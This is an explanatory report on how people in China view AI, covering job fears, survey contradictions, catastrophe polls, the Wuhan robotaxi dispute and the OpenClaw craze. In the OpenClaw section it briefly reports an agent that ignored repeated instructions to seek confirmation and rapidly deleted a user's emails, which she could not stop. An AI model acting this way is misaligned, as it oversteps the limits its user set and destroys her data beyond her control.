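### Local and migrant factory workers

*Little to Lose*, a 2025 article by Wu and Sun in The China Quarterly, found that most factory workers in Guangdong, the southern export province, were not troubled by new machinery, even though they had little protection. Wu and Sun surveyed more than 2,400 production workers and 600 companies, interviewed managers and workers from 76 firms, and visited 34 factories. Demand for factory labour was rising and employers could not find enough people. In interviews, workers talked more about fewer injuries,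 less monotonous work and better products than about wages or layoffs.

Among those who did worry, the dividing line was household registration, or hukou, which ties a person's access to public services to a particular place. Workers registered in the city where they worked were more worried about displacement than migrants from elsewhere, and more pessimistic about finding a comparable job. Wu and Sun explain this by what each group could do after a layoff:

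- Migrants get little from the job beyond the wage, because they have little or no access to local public services. Another factory job would be about as good.
- They have already left home once and can move again. Many also have land in their home village to fall back on.
- Local workers have better insurance and pensions to lose, and they are reluctant to leave their city.
- Those same benefits make locals more expensive to hire, so an employer choosing between two equally skilled people may prefer the migrant.

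The sample has limits because a government bureau distributed the questionnaires and the researchers could not fully control who received them. Wu and Sun argue that if the bureau had wanted to distort the results, it would have exaggerated the harm to workers, which is not what they found. Workers might still have hesitated to criticise automation on a form from a government that runs a campaign to "replace humans with robots", which could make the whole sample look less worried than it was. Such caution is a weaker explanation for why locals worried more than migrants, unless migrants were also more cautious.

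Both groups were facing factory machines during a labour shortage. The migrants were calm because they could find the same kind of job elsewhere. If AI reduced demand for a whole type of work in every city at once, they would lose that option and might become as worried as locals or more so. This may partly explain why flexible workers, who are also poorly protected, were the more worried group in 2026.

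### How much Chinese work needs physical presence

ChinaTalk's rough estimate is that 72 percent of Chinese workers and 47 percent of American workers have jobs that require physical presence. The calculation for China starts with the more than 400 million blue-collar workers in industry and services, about 53 percent of the workforce, and adds the 22.2 percent who work in agriculture. The sum is about 75 percent, the top of the site's range of 70 to 75 percent.

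In the United States, service occupations (16 percent), construction and natural resources (9 percent) and production and transport (12 percent) together make up 37 percent of employment. Adding shop-floor retail staff raises the blue-collar share to between 45 and 50 percent. The Chinese and US totals use different definitions, and counting shop workers differently could move either by several points, but the gap of about 25 points is probably too large to come from definitions alone. The gap also does not depend on China's many farmers, since blue-collar workers make up 69.4 percent of Chinese employment outside agriculture.

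This estimate describes who is exposed to today's AI better than who is afraid of it. The surveys found that people with less education and flexible workers were among the more worried, though they would be among the least worried if fear closely followed exposure. Some flexible workers are freelance designers or translators, who are exposed. Others make deliveries, and may be worried about driverless vans rather than chatbots.

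### What workers at risk want from the state

*How Does Automation Risk Shape Social Policy Preference?* (Fan, Ning and He, 2022) used a nationally representative Chinese survey and found no evidence that people at higher risk of automation were more likely than others to want the government to redistribute income. They were, however, much more likely to want the government to take responsibility for supporting the old, especially in places with more generous welfare.

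Fan and colleagues attribute the result to how Chinese benefits work. Most redistributive programmes do not depend on employment, so losing a job does not change what a person can claim from them. Pensions are more closely tied to employment, so workers who expect to lose their jobs have reason to worry about old age. Unemployment insurance replaces less than 20 percent of lost income.

The survey took place before ChatGPT. It compares people at one point in time, so it cannot show that automation risk caused the demand. It does suggest that the political effects of job fears may appear as pressure over pensions rather than opposition to AI.

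### Why one survey finds under 10 percent and another 54

The lowest figure comes from a South China Morning Post report that under 10 percent of the Chinese public worried about AI destroying jobs. Wei (2026) links to that report in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, an opinion piece in the same newspaper, as evidence that most Chinese people see AI as a useful tool. Wei also cites a Chinese survey of more than 7,000 people, apparently part of a series in which concern about job displacement fell from 60.5 percent to 39.44 percent in 2025.

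| Who answered | What the figure counts | Share | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese public | Worry about AI destroying jobs | under 10% | Report linked by Wei |
| Chinese public, 2025 | Concern about job displacement | 39.44% | Wei |
| 6,691 people who answered twice | Unease that AI can do their core tasks | 54.3% | 庄 |
| The same people | Worry about replacement by better AI users | 62.0% | 庄 |
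| Young people | Worry about good jobs and AI's impact | 71.59% | ChinaTalk |
| Flexible workers | Worry that AI will directly affect their own work | 75.5% | Quasa |
| Over 3,000 internet users | Worry that AI will devalue their skills | nearly 80% | ChinaTalk |

The surveys sampled different groups, which could explain part of the gap between under 10 and 54 percent. A survey of the whole public includes retired people, students and farmers, who have less reason to fear losing a job. Suppose that 54 percent of people with desk jobs are worried and nobody else is. ChinaTalk estimates that 28 percent of workers have desk jobs, so about 15 percent of all workers would be worried. China has about 730 million workers and 1.1 billion adults, so these worried workers would make up about 10 percent of all adults. Sampling alone could produce the low figure only if nobody without a desk job worried,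 but the other surveys show that many delivery riders, factory workers and students do.

The form of the question is a more likely cause. A survey can ask about each worry separately, or it can ask people to choose their main one from a list. If 54 percent of people worry about AI and their work, but only one in six of them considers it the most serious problem on the list, 9 percent would choose it, and both surveys would be accurate. Adding new options to a list can also lower the figure, which might explain some of the steep fall that Wei reports. That fall is otherwise hard to reconcile with the rise in personal anxiety that Tencent and Fudan measured a few months later.

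Citigroup found that people in China tend to worry less about their own jobs than about jobs in general, and the same is true in Britain. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that six in ten people in Britain think AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates, but that there is somewhat less concern about people's own jobs. This tendency poorly explains the gap between the Chinese surveys. The low Chinese figure appears to be about jobs in general and the 54.3 percent is about people's own tasks, so the tendency should have produced a gap in the opposite direction.

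Around half of Chinese workers who answer online surveys probably feel some unease about what AI means for their own work. Far fewer would name it as their greatest worry, and nobody has measured how many expect to lose their job within a given time.

### Job loss beside other worries

Chinese respondents have rarely reported job loss as their only worry about AI, and it has not always been their largest. Soo (2018), in *The increasing use of artificial intelligence is stoking privacy concerns in China*, reported on a survey of 8,000 people by the state broadcaster CCTV and Tencent Research, in which 76.3 percent saw some forms of AI as a threat to their privacy. Public discussion at the time was more about cameras and personal data than about AI that generates text.

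By 2023 fraud had become a prominent concern. The Academy found that 49.4 percent of respondents had followed news of criminals using AI for telecom fraud, more than followed any other recent AI story on its list. Two months earlier, police had publicised the case of a businessman in Fuzhou who lost 4.3 million yuan in ten minutes. People can follow a story without being afraid, but Yang and Zhang conclude that people pay most attention to AI news that could affect them personally. Misinformation mattered more to the advisers and company staff in Sheehan's small 2026 exercise, who ranked it just above jobs.

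The most common concern in Wei's figures for 2025 was that people who rely too much on AI will lose their own abilities. It was chosen by 45.79 percent of respondents, about six points more than chose job displacement. The two concerns are related, since a worker whose skills have weakened is easier to replace.

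## Surveys that ask Chinese respondents about catastrophe

Few surveys in China offer extinction or loss of control as an answer, so the absence of catastrophe from their results is weak evidence of what people believe. When researchers have asked about it directly, respondents have often accepted that AI could threaten humanity, but far fewer have said they are worried about it.

### A general sample from 2026

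The best evidence about the Chinese public comes from a study of military AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) uses a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including 1,000 in China. Ipsos polled them online between January 28 and March 2, 2026, with quotas for age, gender and region. The sample represents only adult internet users, but it is much closer to the public than a sample of students or specialists.

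Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongest disagreement) to 7 (strongest agreement), so 4 is neutral.

| Average agreement, from 1 to 7 | China | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled AI development could threaten human survival | 4.89 | 5.33 | 5.59 |
| AI is likely to cause widespread job losses and unemployment | 4.67 | 5.29 | 5.23 |
| As AI takes over decisions, we risk losing control over our lives | 4.20 | 5.11 | 5.27 |
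| AI will help humanity deal with existential threats | 5.14 | 5.03 | 4.44 |

Chinese respondents agreed slightly more that AI could threaten human survival than that it would cause mass unemployment, a difference that chance would rarely produce in a sample of this size. If the answers followed a bell curve, about 60 percent of Chinese respondents leaned towards agreeing with the statement about survival and about 54 percent with the one about jobs, compared with roughly three-quarters and two-thirds of Americans. The statement about survival also scored higher in every other country except Italy.

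This result is evidence against the idea that Chinese people find an AI catastrophe unthinkable, but weaker evidence that they fear one. The statement about survival is only about what "uncontrolled" development "could" do, so someone who trusts the government to keep AI under control can easily agree with it. The statement about jobs has no such condition. Both also measure what people think is true, which may have little to do with how much it bothers them.

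Of the nine countries, respondents in China agreed least with the statement about losing control over our lives, averaging more than half a point below Finland, the next lowest. The statement is about machines making decisions for people, so it only partly overlaps with loss of control over the AI systems themselves. Chinese respondents agreed more strongly that machines should never decide over life and death without human control. Their average of 5.49 was well above neutral, but it was also the lowest of the nine countries.

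Translation may account for some of the gap between China and the other countries. In the mainland questionnaire, the ends of the scale read more like "strongly oppose" and "strongly endorse", while the Taiwanese version uses the ordinary words for disagreeing and agreeing. A mainland respondent who took the labels literally might "oppose" the loss of jobs or control because it is bad, even if they thought it likely. This would make Chinese respondents look less concerned than they are, though nobody knows how many people read the scale that way.

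The table also shows that people can be optimistic about AI and still see its dangers. Chinese respondents agreed more that AI would help humanity handle existential threats than that it could become one, while Americans did the reverse. Across the nine countries, respondents who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people may think their own country needs a dangerous technology if rivals are developing it, but they cannot confirm this with their data.

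General samples like this one are scarce. A June 2026 poll by the British research firm Public First covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. GZERO Media (2026) does not list China among the countries polled. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), which compared Germany and China, found that Chinese participants rated AI surpassing human intelligence as fairly risky and criminal misuse as much riskier. Every Chinese participant who rated criminal misuse gave it the maximum score. This unanimity suggests that very few people rated each statement, so the result deserves little weight.

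### The students at Peking and Tsinghua

The most detailed Chinese survey on catastrophic risk is of students at the country's two most prestigious universities, Peking University and Tsinghua. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, collected 1,028 valid responses between April 18 and 20, 2024, about half from each university. They recruited through each university's "Treehole", an online platform open only to current students, and paid each participant between 3 and 20 yuan. About 60 percent of respondents were men, which Corvino and Li believe matches the share of men at the two universities. The answers were anonymous, but students had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid, which may have made some of them cautious.

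Corvino and Li took most of their questions from American polls, especially *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), a poll of 2,444 adults for the think tank Rethink Priorities. The American figures in the table come from that poll, except for the last row, which comes from the polling company YouGov.

| Subject | Peking and Tsinghua students, 2024 | US adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
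| AI will do more good than harm | 80% agree, 7.49% disagree | 48% expect more good, 31% more harm |
| Government should regulate AI | 85.3% agree | 70% agree |
| Pause AI development for at least six months | 35.16% for, 43.29% against | 51% for, 25% against |
| AI will become more intelligent than people | 50% agree, 32.59% disagree | 67% think it at least moderately likely |
| Worry about AI in daily life | 31.2% worried | 28% worry at least a fair amount |
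| AI's place among possible causes of extinction | last | last |
| AI as a threat to the human race | 17.32% worried | 46% concerned |

The students were enthusiastic about AI and wanted the government to regulate it. These views are compatible, since someone may expect AI to do good because they expect the state to supervise it. But the question was about regulation in general, so a student who wanted rules against deepfakes and one who wanted limits on dangerous systems would both have said yes.

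Corvino and Li also asked students whether AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", and 60.7 percent disagreed while 25.68 percent agreed. They read this as support for the view that safe development requires cooperation. But some of the students who disagreed may have thought that AI would not be safe even with cooperation, and the question gave them no way to say so. Corvino and Li note that the answers on regulation and cooperation both match the Chinese government's position, so these are the results that students' caution is most likely to have affected.

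### Last among threats to humanity, third among worries about AI

The students' answers about existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, look contradictory. When asked for the most likely causes of human extinction, they put AI last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. But when they ranked the risks of AI by how much each concerned them, existential risk came third in total score, after surveillance and misinformation, and second when Corvino and Li counted only first choices.

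To answer the first question, students had to weigh AI against every other way humanity might die out. The second was only about AI's own harms and how concerning they were, which depends on how bad a harm would be as well as how likely it is. In the same way, someone might think drowning is the least likely way they will die and still name it as one of their main worries about sailing.

A fairly small group could also have lifted existential risk up the list. Surveillance got the most first choices, with 26.64 percent, so existential risk must have got fewer, and the 17.32 percent who worried about AI as a threat to the human race could have supplied most of them. Existential risk came second in first choices but third in total score. This fits the explanation because it suggests that existential risk had committed supporters, while other students tended to rank it below misinformation.

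The list Corvino and Li report did not include job loss, so the ranking cannot show whether students feared catastrophe more than losing work. The closest option, wealth inequality, ranked below existential risk, but existential risk might have ranked lower if job loss had been an option.

### How far the comparison with Americans holds

Corvino and Li conclude that the students worried less about an existential threat from AI than people in Europe and the United States. The American polls only partly support this. Americans also put AI last among possible causes of extinction. In their case, 4 percent chose it as the most likely, compared with 42 percent for nuclear war. Daily worry about AI was about as common among the students as among the Americans. Support for regulation was higher among the students than in Elsey and Moss's poll, but that poll's question was about a federal agency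 like the one that approves medicines. An earlier American poll with a more general question found 82 percent support, close to the students' 85.3 percent.

The answers about superhuman intelligence also show no clear difference between the students and the Americans. About 67 percent of Americans called it at least "moderately likely" that AI would become more intelligent than people, and about 40 percent called it "highly likely". Among the students, who had to agree or disagree, 50 percent agreed.

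The students' support for a pause was 16 points lower than the Americans', but several differences between the surveys could each have reduced it. Elsey and Moss polled Americans on April 14, 2023, about two weeks after the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems. They told respondents that some technology leaders had signed the letter and others disagreed. The students answered a year later, and the published wording of their question mentioned neither group. They were also young and mostly male, while in the United States women and the oldest adults supported a pause more. It is unclear whether these differences together explain the whole gap.

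The largest relevant gap is in worry about AI as a threat to the human race, which 17.32 percent of students and 46 percent of Americans reported. Harsher wording in the Chinese survey does not seem to explain the gap. Corvino and Li asked about AI's potential to "eventually pose a threat", which should have been easy to agree with because it set no deadline and included threats short of extinction. However, they asked how worried students were and reported the answers as agreement or disagreement that an extinction-level threat was possible. We can't tell how many of the 63.71 percent reported as disagreeing thought such a threat was impossible and how many simply did not worry about it.

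American answers to such questions also vary widely. In the same YouGov poll, 44 percent said AI was at least somewhat likely to cause human extinction. When Elsey and Moss added a time limit, only 9 percent thought extinction was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 percent within fifty. The students look much less unusual compared with those figures.

The comparison is also between elite Chinese students and all American adults, and American data suggest that this difference matters a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites two polls that used the same statement, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2023, 70 percent of American voters agreed. A year later, about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did, according to *Harvard Undergraduate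 Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, 2024). This 30-point gap is about as large as the gap between the Chinese students and American adults.

The Harvard result shows that elite students can be a very poor guide to their own country's opinion, though it does not prove that Chinese students are less worried than the Chinese public. The survey of Chinese students is still useful because many graduates of Peking and Tsinghua go on to influential positions, and their views may eventually affect policy. The nine-country study is better for comparing the Chinese and American publics. It also found Chinese respondents less inclined than Americans to see AI as a threat to survival, but its figures do not suggest that most of them dismissed the idea.

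### Two earlier surveys from Zeng Yi's research centres

Chinese researchers were asking the public about existential risk before ChatGPT made AI a common topic. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, directs the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance and founded the Center for Long-term AI. Between May and July 2021, his team collected 1,032 valid responses to a survey about "strong AI", defined as AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence in every respect. In *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun (2023) report that 68.41 percent of respondents said strong AI would pose a risk to human existence, but 77.13 percent wanted it developed.

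These two groups must overlap. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45 percent of respondents thought strong AI endangered human existence and wanted it anyway. Holding both views may have been easier because strong AI seemed distant, since the most popular date for its arrival was 2050. (Around 90 percent chose some date, including the many who chose 2050. Corvino and Li mistakenly report this figure as the share who expected strong AI only after 2120.) Respondents also thought strong AI would greatly raise productivity, and 69 percent believed it could live in harmony with humans.

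When Zeng and Sun asked Chinese respondents to describe the risks in their own words, they most often mentioned problems caused by uncontrollable AI. Unemployment and inequality were also common answers. The questionnaire was about strong AI, however, which naturally led respondents towards loss of control.

The 68.41 percent figure is not an estimate of public opinion, because the team spread the questionnaire partly through its own contacts on WeChat, and more than half of respondents worked or studied in AI or another natural science. People outside AI were more convinced of the danger than those in the field, so the technical background of many respondents may have lowered the figure. But people who choose to fill in a questionnaire about strong AI may be unusually interested in its dangers, which would raise it.

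Zeng's centres ran another survey within days of the 2023 open letter. 566 people across China had answered by April 4. The results appear in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023).

- 27.39 percent supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months.
- 5.65 percent wanted a six-month pause on all research into large models.
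- 30.57 percent opposed a pause.
- 29.51 percent did not believe a pause would work.

Some supporters of a pause mentioned loss of control, threats to human existence and even the enslavement of humanity. Others mentioned unemployment or misuse. Opponents often argued that large models did more good than harm, or that stopping was impossible. A few thought the models were so overrated that the fears were pointless.

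Respondents were much less divided about rules. In total, 90.81 percent supported a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services, including more than four in five of those who opposed the pause. The later survey of students had a similar result, with little support for a pause and strong support for regulation. In both surveys, a pause meant giving something up, while people could support regulation without accepting any particular sacrifice.

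This sample was also far from typical. More than 92 percent had heard of large AI models and 85 percent had used them, at a time when the technology was still new to most people. The survey is now mainly of historical interest. It shows that Chinese people who followed AI in early 2023 knew the arguments about catastrophe, and that about a third backed some kind of pause.

### Policy specialists in 2024 and 2026

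Sheehan's ranking exercise with about a dozen policy specialists is the only one of these sources that ranked employment and catastrophic risk on the same list at two different times. Jobs rose from sixth of seven risks to second. Sheehan does not say where catastrophic risk ranked in either year, but it must have ranked third or lower in 2026, since misinformation and jobs took the top two places.

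The specialists may have been as worried about catastrophe as before, because a ranking shows only which risks people put ahead of others. When jobs climbed from sixth to second, four other risks had to drop a place even if nobody's concern about them had changed. Concern about all seven risks could have grown in those two years, with concern about jobs growing fastest.

With so few participants, two or three people changing their minds could also move a risk several places in the rankings. Sheehan warns of selection bias and says they may not reflect deeply held beliefs. He trusts the rise in concern about jobs mainly because he sees the same change across the wider Chinese AI policy community.

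The specialists' rankings indicate what people close to Chinese regulators and companies, who can influence both, consider urgent. They could overstate or understate the public's concern about catastrophe. Specialists probably know more than most people about scientists' warnings of catastrophe, which could lead them to rank it higher than the public would. But their work also exposes them to the government's priorities, which by 2026 included employment, and this could lead them to rank catastrophe lower.

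## Protests, online talk and the rush to learn AI tools

Unlike survey answers, what people do and post does not depend on a pollster's wording. The best-known public reactions to AI in China have been about livelihoods, and none has been about catastrophic risk. But the people who protest, queue or post are a small and unusual part of the public, and censors can remove what they write.

### The Wuhan robotaxi dispute

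In the summer of 2024, driverless taxis in Wuhan, a city of about 14 million people, set off a national argument about AI and jobs. According to Bangkok Post's *Baidu robotaxis draw complaints from human drivers*, Baidu, a search and AI company, had launched its Apollo Go service there in August 2022. NBC New York reports that in March 2024 Baidu began running cars with no staff on board 24 hours a day in some districts.

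Baidu's robotaxi rides were cheap because the company subsidised them. Sixth Tone's *Baidu’s Mass Robotaxi Rollout Stirs Heated Debate in China* gives fares of 4 to 16 yuan for a 10-kilometre trip, compared with 18 to 30 yuan in an ordinary ride-hailing car. Fortune's *China’s gig workers stress over their incomes* (2024) describes a trip of almost that length that cost about 14 yuan after a discount of nearly 26 yuan. At full price it would have cost more than a ride with a human driver, so drivers were losing customers mainly because of the subsidy.

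Ride-hailing drivers were already struggling. Astro Awani reports that China had 7 million registered drivers, up from 4.4 million two years earlier, and that some had taken up driving after losing other work. In May 2024, the Wuhan authorities warned that the city's ride-hailing market was becoming saturated.

On June 20 a local taxi company, Wuhan Jianshe, complained to the authorities in a letter. It said that four of its 159 taxis had stopped work since April because of falling income, and it called for more limits on where the driverless cars could go. It also accused technology companies of snatching drivers' "rice bowls", a Chinese expression for livelihoods. Sheehan notes that more of the letter is about ride-hailing apps than about robotaxis, but people online argued over the lines about robotaxis.

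On July 7, an Apollo Go car hit a pedestrian. Baidu told Liu (*Baidu RoboTaxi Bumps Into Jaywalker*, 2024) that the person had run across the road as the lights changed and the car began to move. Doctors found no obvious external injuries. Social media users largely sided with Baidu because the pedestrian had broken the law, according to The Star's *A driverless car hits a person crossing against the light in China* (2024), though Sheehan describes opinion as split.

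Video of the accident turned a local dispute into a national one. Within three days, Apollo Go was among the top ten trending hashtags on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. One popular hashtag was a question about whether driverless cars were stealing taxi drivers' livelihoods. Moomoo's *Unease spreads in China about super cheap robot taxis* quotes one user who wrote, "They'll steal your rice bowl." Others replied that the rides were cheap and convenient. Sun Liping, a sociologist at Tsinghua University, argued that creating jobs should come before technological progress, according to China Policy's *social science scholars against robotaxi over unemployment*.

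It is hard to tell whether the letter or the collision did more to start the argument. Sheehan says the letter stirred up debate a couple of weeks before the collision, but TechNode's *Baidu shares surge on growth prospects of robotaxi business* (2024) says it spread online the same week. Baidu's share price rose 10.1 percent in Hong Kong that Wednesday, apparently because investors took the taxi company's complaint as a sign that the service was working.

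The robotaxis had a small share of the market. City officials said there were 400 of them, each completing up to 20 orders a day, for a total of at most 8,000 rides. Ride-hailing drivers averaged 13.2 orders a day. Wuhan had tens of thousands of ride-hailing cars, according to the South China Morning Post's *In Wuhan, driverless taxis offer a peek into the future*. Even 20,000 cars would have carried more than 260,000 rides a day, over thirty times as many as the robotaxis. Losses could still be serious in the districts where Baidu concentrated its cars, and the company planned to add 1,000 more by the end of the year. Some Wuhan drivers told Bloomberg, in a report republished by Fortune, that they were not worried at the current numbers.

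Residents complained about traffic as well as jobs. Moomoo reports that they had left 324 messages about Apollo Go on the city's message board by July 10, several of which described cars that stalled at green lights and blocked traffic. Locals called the cars "silly radishes", a pun on the brand's Chinese name.

It is uncertain whether drivers also went on strike. A contact told Sheehan that taxi drivers had paralysed the service by repeatedly hailing robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute, but he searched online and found no mention of it. *(Robots) serve the people* (2026), an article in The Economist, states as fact that drivers organised strikes and protests in Wuhan in 2024, and that city officials responded by telling Baidu to stop publicising its robotaxi figures. ChinaTalk writes more cautiously of scattered protests "or something at least close to them". None of the three accounts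 gives an exact date, the number of participants or any of their names, and all three may rely on the same few people. Some collective action probably took place, since officials later treated the dispute as a serious warning about jobs, but its form and size remain unknown.

### The queues for OpenClaw

In 2026 large crowds gathered over AI again, this time to get a program called OpenClaw. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger had released it in November 2025. It runs on a user's own computer and connects an AI model of the user's choice to email, calendars and other software, so that it can carry out tasks such as answering messages. Chinese users called using it "raising a lobster", after its logo.

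On March 1, Tencent's cloud division offered its own staff several hundred free trial vouchers, which ran out in less than 20 seconds, according to KrASIA's *Tencent gets bolder with agentic AI as OpenClaw sparks hype and competition*. Colleagues then asked how to install OpenClaw, and the division decided to hold a public event on March 6. Nearly 1,000 people, including students, retirees and office workers, lined up outside the company's Shenzhen headquarters, reports Gordon (2026) in *‘Raise a lobster’*. *OpenClaw AI mania in China* describes one participant who waited about three hours for an installation that took a few minutes.

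Local governments encouraged the craze. A district of Shenzhen offered grants of up to 10 million yuan to companies with a single owner, and the city of Wuxi offered up to 5 million for uses of OpenClaw in robotics and industry. Freelance engineers charged 500 yuan to install the program at a customer's home or office, and also charged to remove it.

Running costs were a common reason to give up OpenClaw. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) quotes the blogger Yuan Guoxing, who estimated that serious work cost tens or even hundreds of yuan a day in model fees. He wrote that people who installed OpenClaw worried about affording it, while others worried about falling behind. Reuters' *OpenClaw Craze Turns Ordinary Chinese into 'Lobster' Farmers* (2026) reports that a user of the platform Rednote complained of being "harvested by the future"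 in a post titled "Goodbye OpenClaw".

The Next Web (2026) reports that China had roughly double the OpenClaw activity of the United States in the spring. By September, the United States had more copies running, and a Chinese technology outlet had called OpenClaw a "relic of the past", according to Semafor's *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (2026).

Few people joined the rush to use OpenClaw, and those who queued for it were not a representative sample of the public. The Next Web counted 2 million active OpenClaw users in late March. Even if all of them had been in China, they would have been about 0.3 percent of the country's 700 million users of generative AI. Counting people who used Chinese companies' own versions of the program would raise that share.

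### Enthusiasm or career panic

The Asset, a financial magazine, described the queues as another example of people in China keeping an open mind about AI. But Poe Zhao, a writer whom Sheehan quotes, saw something "closer to grassroots career panic". Zhao blamed a poor job market and repeated messages on short-video platforms telling people to learn an AI tool and get a high-paying job.

Someone who loves gadgets and someone who fears for their job would both turn up early, bring a laptop and ask the engineer a lot of questions, so a photograph of the queue doesn't show why people came. One person may also have both motives. Shujing He, the Plenum analyst, told the Associated Press that people who worry about being replaced are often eager to try AI-based businesses.

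Interviews are more useful, and they support both accounts. In Sixth Tone's *The Enthusiasm and Anxiety Behind China’s OpenClaw Craze*, Chen Hao, a student who works in his university's careers office, said people feared they "may be excluded before they even begin" if they did not keep up with AI. That is a fairly clear case of career panic, but career panic does not fit two retirees who had no jobs to lose. Fan Xinquan, a 60-year-old former electronics worker, told Reuters that he wanted to organise his knowledge of the industry. Bai Yiyun hoped for a side business but did not know whether anyone made money from one.

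Price is a simpler explanation for part of the crowd. Tencent was giving away a service that otherwise cost 500 yuan, nearly two days' pay for an average employee of a private urban firm. Waiting three hours to save that much is reasonable, whatever a person thinks about the future of work.

The craze's quick end also doesn't show whether people joined out of curiosity or anxiety. Curious people get bored with a tool that is expensive and hard to use, but anxious people may also drop it for the next one. Better evidence would come from asking people in the queue whether they would have come if none of their colleagues or classmates used the program.

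More than 250,000 people bought basic AI courses in 2023, Qian reports in Asterisk, and she describes the buyers as terrified of becoming obsolete. She sees the courses and the queues as examples of the "last bus" mentality. Paying for a course shows more commitment than accepting a free installation, but buyers may have been hoping for a better job rather than trying to keep the one they had. They also made up only about one in 3,000 Chinese workers.

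In a 2025 survey that Sixth Tone cites without naming the pollster, 50.2 percent of respondents were "very excited" about AI, 46.3 percent were both excited and worried, and 3.5 percent were only worried. If the sample was sound, many people in the queues were probably both excited and worried.

OpenClaw also let users experience losing control of an AI system on a small scale. A commentary from Fudan University describes a safety specialist at the American company Meta who repeatedly told her agent not to act without confirmation. It began rapidly deleting her emails, and she could not stop it from her phone. The agent had probably lost the instruction when it compressed a long record of its work to save space. Loss of control on a vast scale would involve the same kind of failure in a system that nobody could switch off. But Chinese warnings during the craze mostly concerned leaked data,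 malicious add-ons and unexpected bills, which affect the person who installs the program.

### Jokes, searches and cloned voices

Memes about AI replacing people have often spread widely on the Chinese internet. One well-known example is colleague.skill, created by the software developer Tianyi Zhou. A "skill" is an add-on that gives an AI agent a new ability, and this one supposedly "distills" co-workers so that they keep delivering value after AI has replaced them. The joke is partly about colleagues, since one of them has to do the copying. This fits the Tencent and Fudan finding that more respondents feared people who know AI better than feared AI itself. The joke also resembles the real work of Du Qinchun, the Chengdu translator who earns money by training a model to translate. However, people share jokes because they are funny, so a meme's popularity is weak evidence of how many people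 are afraid.

ChinaTalk also cites search data as a sign that AI anxiety is growing. Unlike posts, searches include people who would never complain in public. But people may search for "AI anxiety" because they feel it themselves, are writing an essay or have just seen the phrase in the news. A rise in searches shows that the idea is getting more attention, but not necessarily that more people are anxious.

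In March 2026 several well-known voice actors publicly protested that companies were collecting their voices without permission and using them to train AI, generate speech and make money. They seem to have protested through public statements rather than strikes. Chinese performers have no industry-wide union contract like the one in Hollywood, so they depend on publicity and the courts.

These actors were defending something they owned as well as their future work. A clear rule about consent would address much of their complaint, but it would do little for a performer who loses work to an entirely artificial voice. Screen actors already face a similar threat. The number of live-action short dramas made for phones fell by about 75 percent in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to Chinese media reports cited in *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders*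 (Chan and Fu, 2026).

### How workers in the layoff interviews responded

None of the several workers Chan and Fu interviewed for their August 2026 Associated Press story described joining a protest. Fei Zhaojun, the laid-off programmer, had doubted until recently that AI could do his work perfectly, though his bosses thought it came close enough. He now thinks most mid-level coding jobs are replaceable. While deciding what to do next, he was making short videos about ordinary people's lives, but they did not earn him a living.

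Wang Zhicheng, 32, wrote scripts for children's educational animation. After the parent company laid off about half of its 13 scriptwriters, he resigned and started a studio that makes picture books. He found AI scripts repetitive and formulaic, and he sees AI as a tool, like a word processor. Yang Zheng, a 29-year-old chemistry teacher, did not feel at all threatened by AI.

Fei was the only person in the story who had been laid off. Each worker responded by looking for an individual way out, such as a new trade, a side business or paid work improving the AI. The interviews cannot show whether such people also worry about catastrophe, because the reporters were writing about employment and chose people with something to say about it.

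### Why data centres cause so little anger

Americans have campaigned against AI data centres over their water use, environmental effects and number. According to ChinaTalk, such complaints rarely appear on the Chinese internet. An international student who did fieldwork in Guizhou, a south-western province with many data centres, found neither hostility nor much pride. Residents typically told her that the centres had "pretty much no impact" on ordinary people. Temporary workers build them, outsiders take the technical jobs, and young locals keep leaving the province. When she pressed residents to name an effect on their lives, they most often mentioned the annual Big Data Expo, a holiday when schools close and families visit technology exhibitions.

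Part of the explanation may be that residents have little power to object. The state owns urban land, and homeowners only have the right to use it for a limited time. Villages own rural land collectively, and village heads often agree to projects that residents never meaningfully approved. Eli Friedman, a Cornell sociologist, told ChinaTalk that in China the village's decision overrides the rights of the person who lives next door. In the United States, one owner who refuses to sell or goes to court can delay a project for years, and environmental review is stronger.

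Weak property rights explain the lack of campaigns against data centres better than they explain people's indifference. The people in Guizhou sounded indifferent rather than angry even when talking privately to a student. People may stop caring about what they cannot change, but it is at least as likely that the data centres do them little noticeable harm. China is also building fewer data centres than the United States, and many city residents have lived beside factories that were worse to live near.

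The Wuhan drivers also had little formal power, but they complained loudly. They could see their fares falling, name the company responsible and write to a city office that could do something about it. Someone who worries that AI might one day escape human control has no visible loss to point to, no company to blame and no such office to write to. The lack of protests is therefore only weak evidence that this worry is rare.

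### What a count of posts can measure

Sun, Jing and colleagues gathered 22,835 comments about the Apollo Go dispute from Weibo, TikTok, Rednote and other platforms for *The effect of technological innovation on taxi-driver profession*. They kept the 6,228 that were directly about taxi drivers and used software to group them by words that tend to appear together. The main topics included family livelihoods, the number of orders, vulnerable workers and unemployment among drivers. Views of drivers' job security were mostly negative.

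Only about 27 percent of the comments were directly about drivers, even though the dispute is best known for the argument over livelihoods. Some of the other comments may have discussed jobs in general. The negative tone is also ambiguous, because someone who pities the drivers and someone who thinks they deserve to go out of business could both write that taxi driving has no future.

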